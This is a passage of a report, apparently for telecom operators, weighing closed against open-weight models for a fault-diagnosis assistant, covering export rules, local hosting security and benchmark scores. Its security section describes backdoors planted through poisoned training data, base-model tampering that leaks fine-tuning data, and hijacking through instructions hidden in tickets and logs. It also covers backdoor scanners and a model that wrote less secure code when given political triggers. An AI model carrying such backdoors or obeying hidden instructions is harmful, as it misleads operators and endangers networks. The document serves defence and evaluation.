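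Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian telecom operator can. Chips that an operator already has will keep working under the rule, but it could delay replacements and extra capacity. An operator in one of these countries that wants to run its assistant locally should apply for the licence and buy spare chips well before it needs them.

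### Restrictions on Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an operator may depend on decisions in both its own capital and Beijing.

The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in mid-October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. A carrier with federal contracts would have to check whether such a ban extends to the tools it uses for that work. In the EU, the proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act could eventually have a similar effect on mobile networks.

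China has proposed export limits of its own. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by China's commerce and science ministries on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any listed technology. The proposal leaves out technology that its owners have already made public by open-sourcing it or publishing research papers.

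谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, that China's commerce ministry would count installing a restricted model locally abroad as an export, but not offering it to foreigners through an interface, an app or a website. A company that wants to open-source a restricted model would qualify for an automatic licence.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises further details from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The limits on large models would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, models with more than two trillion weights, and the ten most capable models in the world. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed the registration and can license their models abroad.

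The American order of June stopped foreigners from using a hosted model, while the proposed Chinese rules would restrict local copies but not hosted access. An operator that buys a closed Chinese model to install on its own machines would be the most exposed. An operator that has downloaded published weights would not be affected, and the automatic licences suggest that Beijing wants open releases to continue.

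According to the same account, the Chinese proposal would ban exports of agents built mainly for critical information infrastructure, which includes telecom networks under Chinese law. A Chinese equipment maker might then be unable to sell a foreign operator an agent for running its network, even if the underlying general model were free to download. The final wording will determine whether the ban covers a tool that only diagnoses faults.

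If an operator's own government bans Chinese models, the operator will have to remove the weights, including any version it has fine-tuned. The wording of the ban would again determine whether it also covers Chinese models fine-tuned by American companies. The operator would still have its fault records, test incidents and prompts, which it could use to prepare another model. It should store these separately from any one model and trace where each base model comes from.

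### A second closed supplier as the remedy

An operator worried about losing access to a closed model can arrange to use a second one from a different developer. This costs much less than buying machines to run an open-weight model, and it would have worked in June, when Fable 5 was off but OpenAI's existing models stayed available. The table compares this option with an open-weight model that the operator already runs on its own machines.

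| | Second closed model | Local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawal** | Works unless both developers withdraw at once | Works |
| **Refusal** | Often fails, because hosted services have similar filters | Usually works |
| **Retirement** | Works, but the operator has two sets of retirement dates to follow | The copy has no retirement date |
| **Price change** | Works, and helps in negotiations | Works, but the machines cost money even when idle |
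| **US order against a developer** | May fail if both developers are American | Works if the operator already has the weights and chips |
| **Ban on Chinese models** | Works if the second model is not Chinese | Fails if the local model is Chinese |

Two American suppliers share a risk, because the US government can restrict either of them with a letter. In June, it also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations, according to reports cited by HSF Kramer. That request delayed a new model but did not remove one that customers were already using. A European operator would spread the risk better by pairing an American model with a European one.

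The refusal problem is also common across hosted services. Several providers' filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff. For security logs, a second closed supplier is a poor substitute for a local model.

GLM-5.2 served Hugging Face well, but an operator could not count on this local model if its government later banned Chinese models. If the operator's main model is American and its spare is Chinese, one government's decision is unlikely to remove both, although the operator's own government could still ban the spare. A local model from a developer in the operator's own country or an allied one would be a safer spare, even if it were somewhat weaker.

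The operator has to keep its spare model ready, whichever one it chooses. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and a spare that nobody has used for a year will probably fail when the operator switches to it. The operator could send 2% of incidents, or 400 a day, to the spare all year and compare the results. If the spare is hosted, the operator also needs a contract that guarantees enough capacity, because when a popular model disappears, many other customers will need a replacement at the same time. A second host also means that a second company receives the operator's data.

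An operator should also plan for losing both models at once. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to diagnose a fault unaided, 20,000 incidents a day would take 5,000 hours, the work of 625 people on eight-hour shifts. Thirty-two people could still handle the 1,000 incidents that affect the most customers. Those engineers would need to keep diagnosing some faults without the assistant, because the skill fades when they only approve a model's proposals.

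## Security of a model run on the operator's own machines

A spare model on the operator's own machines protects it against losing a supplier, and it is tempting to assume that a local model is also more secure. People who equate local with secure usually rely on four premises:

- A model file contains only numbers, so downloading one is harmless.
- A model that passes the operator's tests will behave the same way in service.
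- Outsiders can't reach a server inside the operator's network.
- If outsiders can't reach the server, they can't influence what the model does.

With ordinary care, an operator can ensure that the assumptions about files and servers are true. But no test can rule out hidden behaviour in a model, and outsiders can influence the fault-diagnosis assistant because it reads text they write.

### Harmful files and impostors

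For years, developers commonly distributed models in Pickle, a format that Python programs use to store data. A Pickle file can contain code that runs when the file is opened. Microsoft (2026) warns that an attacker can hide code in a model's files so that loading the model runs it. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code, including one that let an outsider control the user's machine.

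Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the weights and a short description of them. The security company F5 advises users to prefer such data-only formats, scan every file and try a new model in an isolated environment first. Some models also need extra code from their download page. Loading software normally runs that code only with the user's permission, and someone at the operator should read the code before allowing it.

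An operator can also download the wrong model. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally. It uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks showed that a stranger could register an account name that a developer had given up, and software that fetched a model by that name would get the stranger's files. An operator avoids both problems by confirming the address with the developer, copying the files once, and loading only its own copy.

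To check a download by its hash, the operator needs a trustworthy hash to compare with. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless. With cryptographic signing, the developer signs the hashes with a secret key that an impostor lacks, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but the developer could still have released a harmful model. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models after the July intrusion, and an operator with signed files could have checked its own copy without relying on that finding.

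### Behaviour planted in the weights

A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A backdoored assistant could diagnose faults correctly at every site except those with a certain rare word in their names, which it would report as healthy. If the operator's 1,000 test incidents don't include that word, the model will pass the test.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by publishing text that a developer later collects as training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models of 600 million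 to 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

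The experiment shows that planting a simple backdoor takes little text. But producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and 13 billion weights is few compared with the trillion in Mistral Large 4. The experiment also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the tuning that commercial developers do after the main training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Closed models face the same risk, since their developers also train on web pages.

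The result matters more directly for an operator's own fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. An operator that fine-tunes its assistant on a year of customer tickets therefore can't rely on the number of tickets to protect it from a few hundred malicious ones. It should train only on incidents whose cause an engineer has confirmed, leave out customers' free text, and limit how many examples come from any one customer.

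A dishonest developer could also tamper with a base model so that it later reveals the data a customer fine-tunes it on. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, altered four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples, and then queried them as an ordinary user would. In the most successful realistic test, they recovered 76.3% of the questions in the fine-tuning data word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew the questions' opening words. They tested detecting the tampering, fine-tuning for longer and using differential privacy as defenses, but none worked well without making the model considerably less useful.

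This attack depends on the model being trained on the questions as well as the answers, and on the thief being able to send prompts to the fine-tuned model. The operator controls both. Several common training programs include the questions by default, but training on the answers alone should remove most of the risk. The base model's developer can't send prompts to an assistant that only engineers inside the network can use, but it could send them to a public customer-service chatbot built on the same model.

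### Looking for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, looks for three signs of a backdoor. First, when a trigger is present, a backdoored model concentrates on it and nearly ignores the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to repeat the examples used to poison them. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner gets the model to produce text it has memorised, scores fragments of that text for these signs, and lists the most likely triggers. The user needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know what the backdoor does.

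*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights and says the method works best when a trigger always produces the same answer.

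Broader triggers are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model given a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The scanner's method assumes that a trigger will surface by itself in the model's text, but only one of the 512 samples drawn to test this had anything to do with Harry Potter.

Other methods published in 2026 have different weaknesses:

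- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights without running the models, which had only about 360 million weights each. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, it no longer ranked the trigger first, although traces of the trigger remained.
- Tanveer's tool examined 22 models and labelled four of the five backdoored ones as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. An operator that rejected every suspicious model would have had nothing left to run, and one that accepted them would have let in a tampered model.
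- *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes monitoring a model's internal calculations as it works. For a simple trigger, several such detectors had at least a 94% chance of ranking a triggered prompt as more unusual than a normal one. More complex triggers were harder for the older detectors.

A scan takes few resources and is worth running, but a good result does not prove that a model is safe. Getting the files from the original developer and checking its signature protects better against tampering by third parties, because the check fails if anyone has changed the weights since signing. It does not protect against a developer that planted something itself or trained the model on poisoned text. Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, notes that a model on an isolated machine cannot "phone home", whatever its weights contain. He found no public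 record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went from a dormant backdoor to large-scale destruction, although researchers have demonstrated the separate steps.

### Faults and suspicions in Chinese models

An operator that chooses a Chinese model may worry that its developer planted a backdoor. The best-known tests of these models have found weaknesses but have not shown that anyone put them there deliberately.

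The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an AI agent reads, such as emails or websites. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. The DeepSeek model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

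The announcement of these results was openly political and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the measurements wrong, and CAISI's later work seems less political. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it chose its capability tests in advance so that it could not pick them to suit the results.

A Chinese developer's model did better in CAISI's next hijacking tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of Zhipu's model and ran them on its own servers. It hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI has warned that a system that resists old attacks may fail against new ones designed for it, so it also ran a program that kept inventing new attacks on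 each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

This second test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is a rough guide. The American models also ran with the outside filters that their developers give ordinary customers, which may account for part of their lead. Still, GLM-5.2's results show that DeepSeek's weaknesses in 2025 are a poor basis for judging every Chinese model. F5's security scores from July 2026 also varied widely among Chinese models.

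For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gave the model 50 programming tasks. It varied one irrelevant detail, whom or what the code was supposedly for, in 121 ways. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Without any politically sensitive detail, 19% of the answers contained serious security flaws. When the code was supposedly for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases.

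The figure for Tibet comes from 250 answers, so its margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Picking out a striking result from 121 combinations also tends to exaggerate the effect, although CrowdStrike reports statistically significant differences for several of them. Another language model judged whether the code was secure. A human checked 85 of its verdicts and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The study is good evidence that irrelevant political details can make this model's code less secure, but it does not show how the model diagnoses network faults.

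CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line unintentionally linked certain names with bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes this kind of accident more plausible. It found that after training on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave more harmful answers when their instructions mentioned coding. A model from any country can therefore behave as if it had a backdoor even if nobody planted one.

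An operator in Taiwan, for example, could run 1,000 old incidents through a Chinese model twice, once with the real place names and once with neutral ones, and compare the diagnoses. It would be sensible to test an American model the same way. Matsuoka deliberately ignores a model's country of origin, because anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or redistributes a model can also tamper with it. Whether the operator's government allows Chinese models is a separate question.

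### Exposed and unpatched servers

To use a local model, the operator runs a server program, such as the popular free program Ollama, that receives prompts and returns answers. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet. On 48% of them, the model could call tools, which may let a stranger who finds the server do more than generate text.

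Counts of exposed Ollama servers differ widely. The figure of 175,000 includes every server seen at any time over 293 days, and Arghire (2026), in *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, notes that about 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. Censys counted about 10,600 in *Ollama Drama*, after removing machines that looked like decoys for attackers. Even the lowest figure shows that exposing a server by mistake is common, but the counts don't show how many of these servers belong to large companies. A telecom operator is unlikely to put its production assistant on the open internet. A more likely case is an engineer who installs Ollama on a test machine, loads some real incidents and forgets about it.

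The server program can also have flaws. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes one that let an attacker without a password read the server's memory, including access keys and other users' conversations. The researchers who disclosed it estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. The flaw was in the code that loads model files, so a data-only file format is not enough if the software reading it is faulty.

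Ollama's developers released the fix on 25 February 2026, and the researchers published the flaw on 5 May. An operator that installed updates within a month of their release would have been protected before most attackers knew about the flaw. One that waited for news of a serious flaw would have been exposed for those 69 days, and would then have had to update quickly.

The operator can't spend 300 hours revalidating the assistant every time a patch comes out. It could test each patch on a smaller set of 200 old incidents, which two engineers could check in 20 hours at three minutes a proposal, and save the full test for a new model. Air-gapped servers are harder for outsiders to attack, but they tend to run older software because somebody has to carry every patch in. Running only the assistant's software on the server, and requiring a password or key for each connection, gives the operator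 more time to patch it, whether or not it is air-gapped.

### Doing without the host's security staff

A company that rents a model also gets the host's security staff, filters and monitoring for misuse. F5 notes that anyone who runs a model locally is responsible for securing it. CAISI warns that people who host a model themselves can get around any refusals its developer trained into it. An intruder who takes over the operator's server, or an employee with access to it, could use the model to plan an attack without any outside company noticing.

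That risk grows as open-weight models get better at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a Chinese model shortly before its weights were released. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access and a target. A telecom network should be much better defended, but an operator that runs such a model should still protect the server as carefully as it protects its administrators' accounts, and keep records of who uses the model.

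A large host can patch all its machines at once and employ specialists that few operators could afford. It also stores many customers' data in one place, which makes it a more attractive target. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. It was the same kind of mistake as an engineer's forgotten test server, but it exposed far more people. (It concerned DeepSeek's hosted service, so companies running the downloaded weights weren't affected.)

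Most large operators already know how to secure servers because their networks depend on it, but few have specialists in language models. A competent security team can therefore take on the extra server, but will find the model harder to secure. A small regional operator with two or three security staff would probably be safer with a well-run hosted service.

### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

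Agent hijacking works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably tell them apart. Bose and Adyapak list such attacks as a main risk when models read network logs, and say that models hosted inside the company are also vulnerable without isolation and monitoring.

Outsiders can get text to the model through customer tickets, and also through logs, because a router that records a failed login may include the username they typed. Thieves planning to steal copper cable from a remote site could submit a ticket with hidden instructions, which might cause the assistant to attribute the resulting alarms to planned maintenance. They would not have to break into any computer system, and a model on an air-gapped server would process the ticket just as a hosted one would.

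Closed American models resisted attacks longest in CAISI's tests, so a weaker open model may be easier to fool. But repeated attempts can get past even a good defence. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 tries, an attacker who submits 100 tickets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters that look for suspicious text will catch some of these tickets. The operator can also test its own assistant by planting harmless instructions in old incidents and counting how often the diagnosis changes.

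The operator can also keep text written by outsiders away from the model that diagnoses faults. A separate model, with no access to network data, could read each ticket and fill in a form with fixed choices for the type of fault, the time and the area. The diagnosing model would see only the form. An attacker could still report a false fault, but could no longer pass an instruction to the diagnosing model through the ticket. The form would also leave out useful details that its designers did not anticipate.

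### Limiting what the assistant can do

Nobody can guarantee that a model has no backdoor or will ignore every hidden instruction, so the operator has to limit the damage the model could do. Matsuoka argues that the whole system, including the model's tools and permissions, matters more than the model alone. For example, an agent without permission to delete data can't delete it, even if it has a backdoor or follows a hidden instruction.

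| What the assistant can do | Worst likely result if someone misleads it | Limits that contain the damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Return plain text** | A wrong diagnosis, or a real fault dismissed | The engineer checks measurements, and ordinary alarms keep working separately |
| **Look up more data** | It collects data about unrelated customers or sites | Read-only access, restricted to the sites in the incident |
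| **Draft commands** | A busy engineer approves a harmful change | Separate software rejects commands that are not on an approved list |
| **Apply changes** | Outages at many sites | Few changes an hour, automatic reversal, no access to backups or emergency-call routing |

Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never restart a core router", is only more text, and a hidden instruction might override it. Bose and Adyapak recommend giving each component only the access it needs and checking every action before an agent carries it out. The checking software should be simple enough for an engineer to read in full, and should use different credentials from the assistant's.

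Limiting how many changes an assistant can make is a crude but effective defence against a backdoor. An assistant that could act on every incident might make 20,000 changes a day, and a backdoor could turn all of them into faults before anyone understood what was happening. A limit of five changes an hour would cap the total at 120 a day. The operator would also have to deny the assistant's login access to backups of the network settings, which engineers would need to undo the damage.

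## How well open-weight and closed models do telecom work

An operator can limit the damage from wrong diagnoses, but accuracy still matters because, at 20,000 incidents a day, a gain of one percentage point means 200 fewer wrong diagnoses daily. On the telecom industry's own tests, open-weight models with 9 to 31 billion weights that universities and AT&T have trained further on telecom material beat the general closed models tested so far. The best closed models are more accurate only than open-weight models that nobody has adapted to the field, so the tests only partly support people who favour renting closed models for their accuracy. However, the tests favour the adapted models in several ways and cover only part of the assistant's work.

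### The Open Telco tests

The GSMA ranks models on its Open Telco leaderboard by their average score on seven tests. GSMA gives the number of questions in each:

| Test | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **TeleQnA** | 10,000 | Answer multiple-choice questions on standards, research and telecom terms |
| **3GPP-TSG** | 3,780 | Read an excerpt from a 3GPP document and name the working group responsible for it |
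| **TeleMath** | 1,500 | Solve problems in wireless engineering |
| **TeleLogs** | 586 | Find the cause of a slow connection from network measurements |
| **TeleTables** | 500 | Answer questions about tables in 3GPP standards |
| **srsRANBench** | 300 | Answer questions about the code of srsRAN, free software for running a radio network |
| **ORANBench** | 200 | Answer questions on O-RAN, a set of specifications for combining radio equipment from several manufacturers |

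Every test has the same weight in the average, so one ORANBench question counts as much as 50 TeleQnA questions. TeleLogs, the test closest to the assistant's work, counts for a seventh of it. According to GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Scores*, the ranking averages only the tests a model has taken, so a model can move up by skipping a hard one.

In a TeleLogs question, much as in the test-car example from Zhou and colleagues, the model has to choose the cause of a slow download from a list. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question in which the speed fell just as the phone switched cells. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the switch and chose frequent switching as the cause, but the correct answer was a steeply tilted antenna. The researchers' own model calculated that the antenna's tilt was 23 degrees and that the speed had changed by −30.69 megabits per second, then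 applied a fixed rule to the two figures and chose the correct answer.

A person or an ordinary program can calculate the answer to such a question from the rules, but a model that doesn't know the rules has to guess which of several plausible causes the test's designers had in mind.

### Adapting a small open-weight model

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Zhejiang University in China and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with nine billion weights. They prepared 67,427 worked examples. About half cover 3GPP and O-RAN specifications, a fifth cover general telecom knowledge, a sixth are calculations and questions about code, and a tenth, about 7,000 examples, cover network faults.

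Each example has a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Larger language models wrote the reasoning, and the researchers filtered it. For calculations, software repeated the arithmetic. For faults, the reasoning had to agree with a program that applied the diagnostic rules. The researchers also cut off each chain before its conclusion and kept the example only if a model could still reach the right answer from what was left.

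In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the examples word by word. Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

adapted weights = W + (α / r) · B · A

W is one of the model's grids of weights. A and B are two much thinner grids whose product is the same size as W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while A and B together contain about a million at the rank the researchers used, r = 128. The constant α controls the strength of the addition, and the researchers set it to 2r. After two passes through the examples, the model averaged 75.2% on the seven tests but only 42% on TeleLogs.

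In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to how each compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (mark − group's average mark) / standard deviation of the group's marks

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The researchers used DAPO, a method that discards such groups and draws other questions instead. After 100 updates, the model's average score had risen to 82.1% and its TeleLogs score to 75%. GRPO, the simpler method on which DAPO builds, reached 77.2% and 51% from the same starting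 point.

Reinforcement learning works badly on a model that lacks the relevant facts. In a longer paper of September 2026, also called *TelecomGPT-R1*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the unadapted model which 3GPP group was responsible for a procedure involving authentication. It chose the security group on every attempt, but the answer was the architecture group, so the training had no correct answer to reward. Stronger models had similar gaps. Even when given the correct answer, teacher models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote valid reasoning for only about half of the questions of this kind. When the researchers also supplied the missing facts, the teachers wrote valid reasoning for all of them.

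The September paper also measures how much data adaptation takes. The nine-billion-weight model averaged 53.7% before adaptation, 62.2% with about 1,000 examples, 74.1% with about 10,000, and 83.4% with the full new set of 104,880. TeleLogs benefited most from a change in the marking. The program began to give half a mark to answers with every necessary calculation correct and the right cause named, but the wrong option selected from the list. The model reached 87.5% with this partial credit and 58% without it.

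An operator could use the same method on its own incidents, since the researchers needed only one machine with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Marking the answers would be the hard part, because real faults seldom come with a rule that settles the cause. The operator would have to use causes its engineers had confirmed, and it would have far fewer of those than alarms.

### The scores

Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026) reports that the larger TelecomGPT-R1, with 27 billion weights, came out in June under Apache 2.0 with the highest score any model had achieved. The table gives scores from the two TelecomGPT-R1 papers, and its fourth column leaves out TeleTables for a reason explained below.

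| Model | Type | All seven tests | Without TeleTables | TeleLogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TelecomGPT-R1-27B** | Open-weight, adapted | 89.6% | 89.9% | 99.0% |
| **AT&T's OTel 8.3B for questions and answers** | Adapted, listed as internal to AT&T | 86.0% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| **TelecomGPT-R1-9B, September version** | Open-weight, adapted | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.5% |
| **TelecomGPT-R1-9B, first version** | Open-weight, adapted | 82.1% | 81.5% | 75.0% |
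| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Closed, general | 75.6% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Closed, general | 73.3% | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| **GPT-5** | Closed, general | 71.9% | 77.7% | 78.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | Open-weight, general | 59.3% | 64.5% | 40.0% |

Newer models have superseded all four general models in the table. OpenAI now offers GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Google Gemini 4, and DeepSeek has released V4. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what an unadapted open-weight model can do now. The current closed models would probably also do better than their predecessors, so the adapted models' lead over them may be smaller than the lead in the table.

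Part of the lead also comes from an easier test. Wang and colleagues ran their own models on the "Easy" version of TeleTables. In their table, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with no telecom adaptation, scored 77.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48%, so the closed models were almost certainly tested on a harder version. Leaving out TeleTables cuts the first TelecomGPT-R1-9B's lead over Gemini from 6.5 points to 1.3. The larger model still leads Gemini by nearly ten points, but falls just behind AT&T's much smaller model.

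The closed models also seem to have answered fewer questions. The GSMA offers a short version of its tests with 1,700 questions, and 1,300 of those are in TeleQnA, ORANBench and srsRANBench. That leaves 400 for the other four tests, or 100 each if they are the same size. On those four tests, every score for a general closed model is a whole number, as it would be with 100 questions. A model that gets 78 out of 100 questions right has a margin of error of about eight points either way. On that basis, the TeleLogs scores of GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the first TelecomGPT-R1-9B are too close to rank. The larger TelecomGPT-R1 scored 99%, which is clearly higher.

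### AT&T's OTel models

AT&T and its partners took a similar approach on a larger scale. For OTel 1.0, Tavakkoli and colleagues collected about 1.1 million raw examples and kept 326,767. The strict filtering was justified because quality varied widely. When they trained separate search models on different portions of the raw data and tested them on the same questions, the best model ranked the right passage first 71.1% of the time and the worst did so 3.9% of the time. An operator that trains a model on old tickets and manuals should expect similar variation in the quality of that data.

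The project released 30 models. Ten turn text into lists of numbers for searching, three rank the passages that a search finds, and 17 are language models with 270 million to 32 billion weights. The researchers scored the ranking models 1 when the first relevant passage came top of the list, ½ when it came second, ⅓ when third, and so on. Training raised the average score from between 0.35 and 0.42 to more than 0.94. The language models improved much less, by 3.7 to 10 percentage points, and the best reached 88.2%. An operator that rents a closed model could therefore still gain a lot by running open search models on its own documents.

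The 88.2% comes from Tavakkoli and colleagues' own test, not a leaderboard, and measures how well a model answers once the search has found the relevant passages. They held back a tenth of their examples, gave the models those passages, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judge the answers against the passages and a reference answer.

OTel 2.0 is built on the 31-billion-weight version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0* gives the model's leaderboard average as 91.74%, about two points above the larger TelecomGPT-R1. According to the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *OTel 2.0 LLM 31B IT*, the project started with about 15 billion tokens of standards and other technical material and trained on about 440 billion tokens. It used other language models to generate new text from the documents, so the model saw the same facts in many forms.

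According to the documentation, the training also left out records of failures and anomalies, performance figures, radio measurements and signalling inside the 5G core. These make up much of the fault-diagnosis assistant's input. The documentation cautions that knowledge of the standards is no substitute for experience with live network data. The training also included no examples of using telecom tools. OTel 2.0 is a strong candidate for answering engineers' questions about specifications, but an operator would have to test it on faults before using it to diagnose them.

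### How far to trust the scores

TelecomGPT-R1 was trained on questions very like those in the fault test, TeleLogs. For the first version, Wang and colleagues made the fault examples with an existing method that pairs phone measurements with cell settings to explain speeds below 600 megabits per second, the same task as in TeleLogs. For the September version, they removed training examples that exactly matched a test question, but this would not remove new questions built on the same rules with different numbers. A score of 99% therefore means that the model has learned the rules and applies them almost without mistakes, not that it would find the cause of 99% of faults on a network where the causes are not on a list.

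The comparison would be fairer if the closed models were also given the rules. An operator could paste its diagnostic thresholds into a closed model's prompt, which adds a few hundred tokens per incident and needs no training. Adaptation has a clearer advantage when the knowledge is too large or too scattered to fit in a prompt.

The GSMA runs the leaderboard and also supplied the initial 15 billion tokens of OTel 2.0's training set, to which AT&T and its partners added more data from AT&T. Powell announced in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that the model had taken first place, and he and two colleagues from the GSMA are listed among its contributors. Nothing suggests that the GSMA has favoured AT&T, and it publishes the questions and software that lets operators run the tests themselves. But publishing the questions also makes it easier for developers to train on them, deliberately or not.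 Many of the questions come from the same public standards as the training data, so a model may recall both an excerpt and the working group that wrote it.

Test settings can also change a score. In *Questions about this leaderboard* on Hugging Face, the user htkong pointed out that two Open Telco leaderboards gave quite different results for GPT-5. An operator comparing two models should run both on the same questions with the same settings.

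The scores also don't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*, had three sizes of Google's older Gemma 3 answer telecom questions and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models gave nearly every answer a 4 or a 5, right or wrong. The researchers then had each model criticise its own reasoning several times in a separate step and averaged the ratings, which made them more reliable. But for the largest model, only 78% of the TeleQnA answers with an average rating of 4.5 or more were right, compared with about 74% of all its answers. Saenko and colleagues suggest that such highly rated answers could skip human review. In a fault-diagnosis assistant with the same accuracy, more than one in five of the unreviewed answers would be wrong.

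### From diagnosis to repair

Unlike the leaderboard's seven tests, ZTE's TeleCom-Bench includes writing a repair plan. Besides testing knowledge, Xiao and colleagues divided the handling of a network problem into six tasks and tested eight models on each. Five of the models have published weights (two versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2) and three are closed (Gemini 2.5, Grok 4.1 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro). Most of these models now have newer versions.

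| Task | Lowest score | Best open-weight | Best closed |
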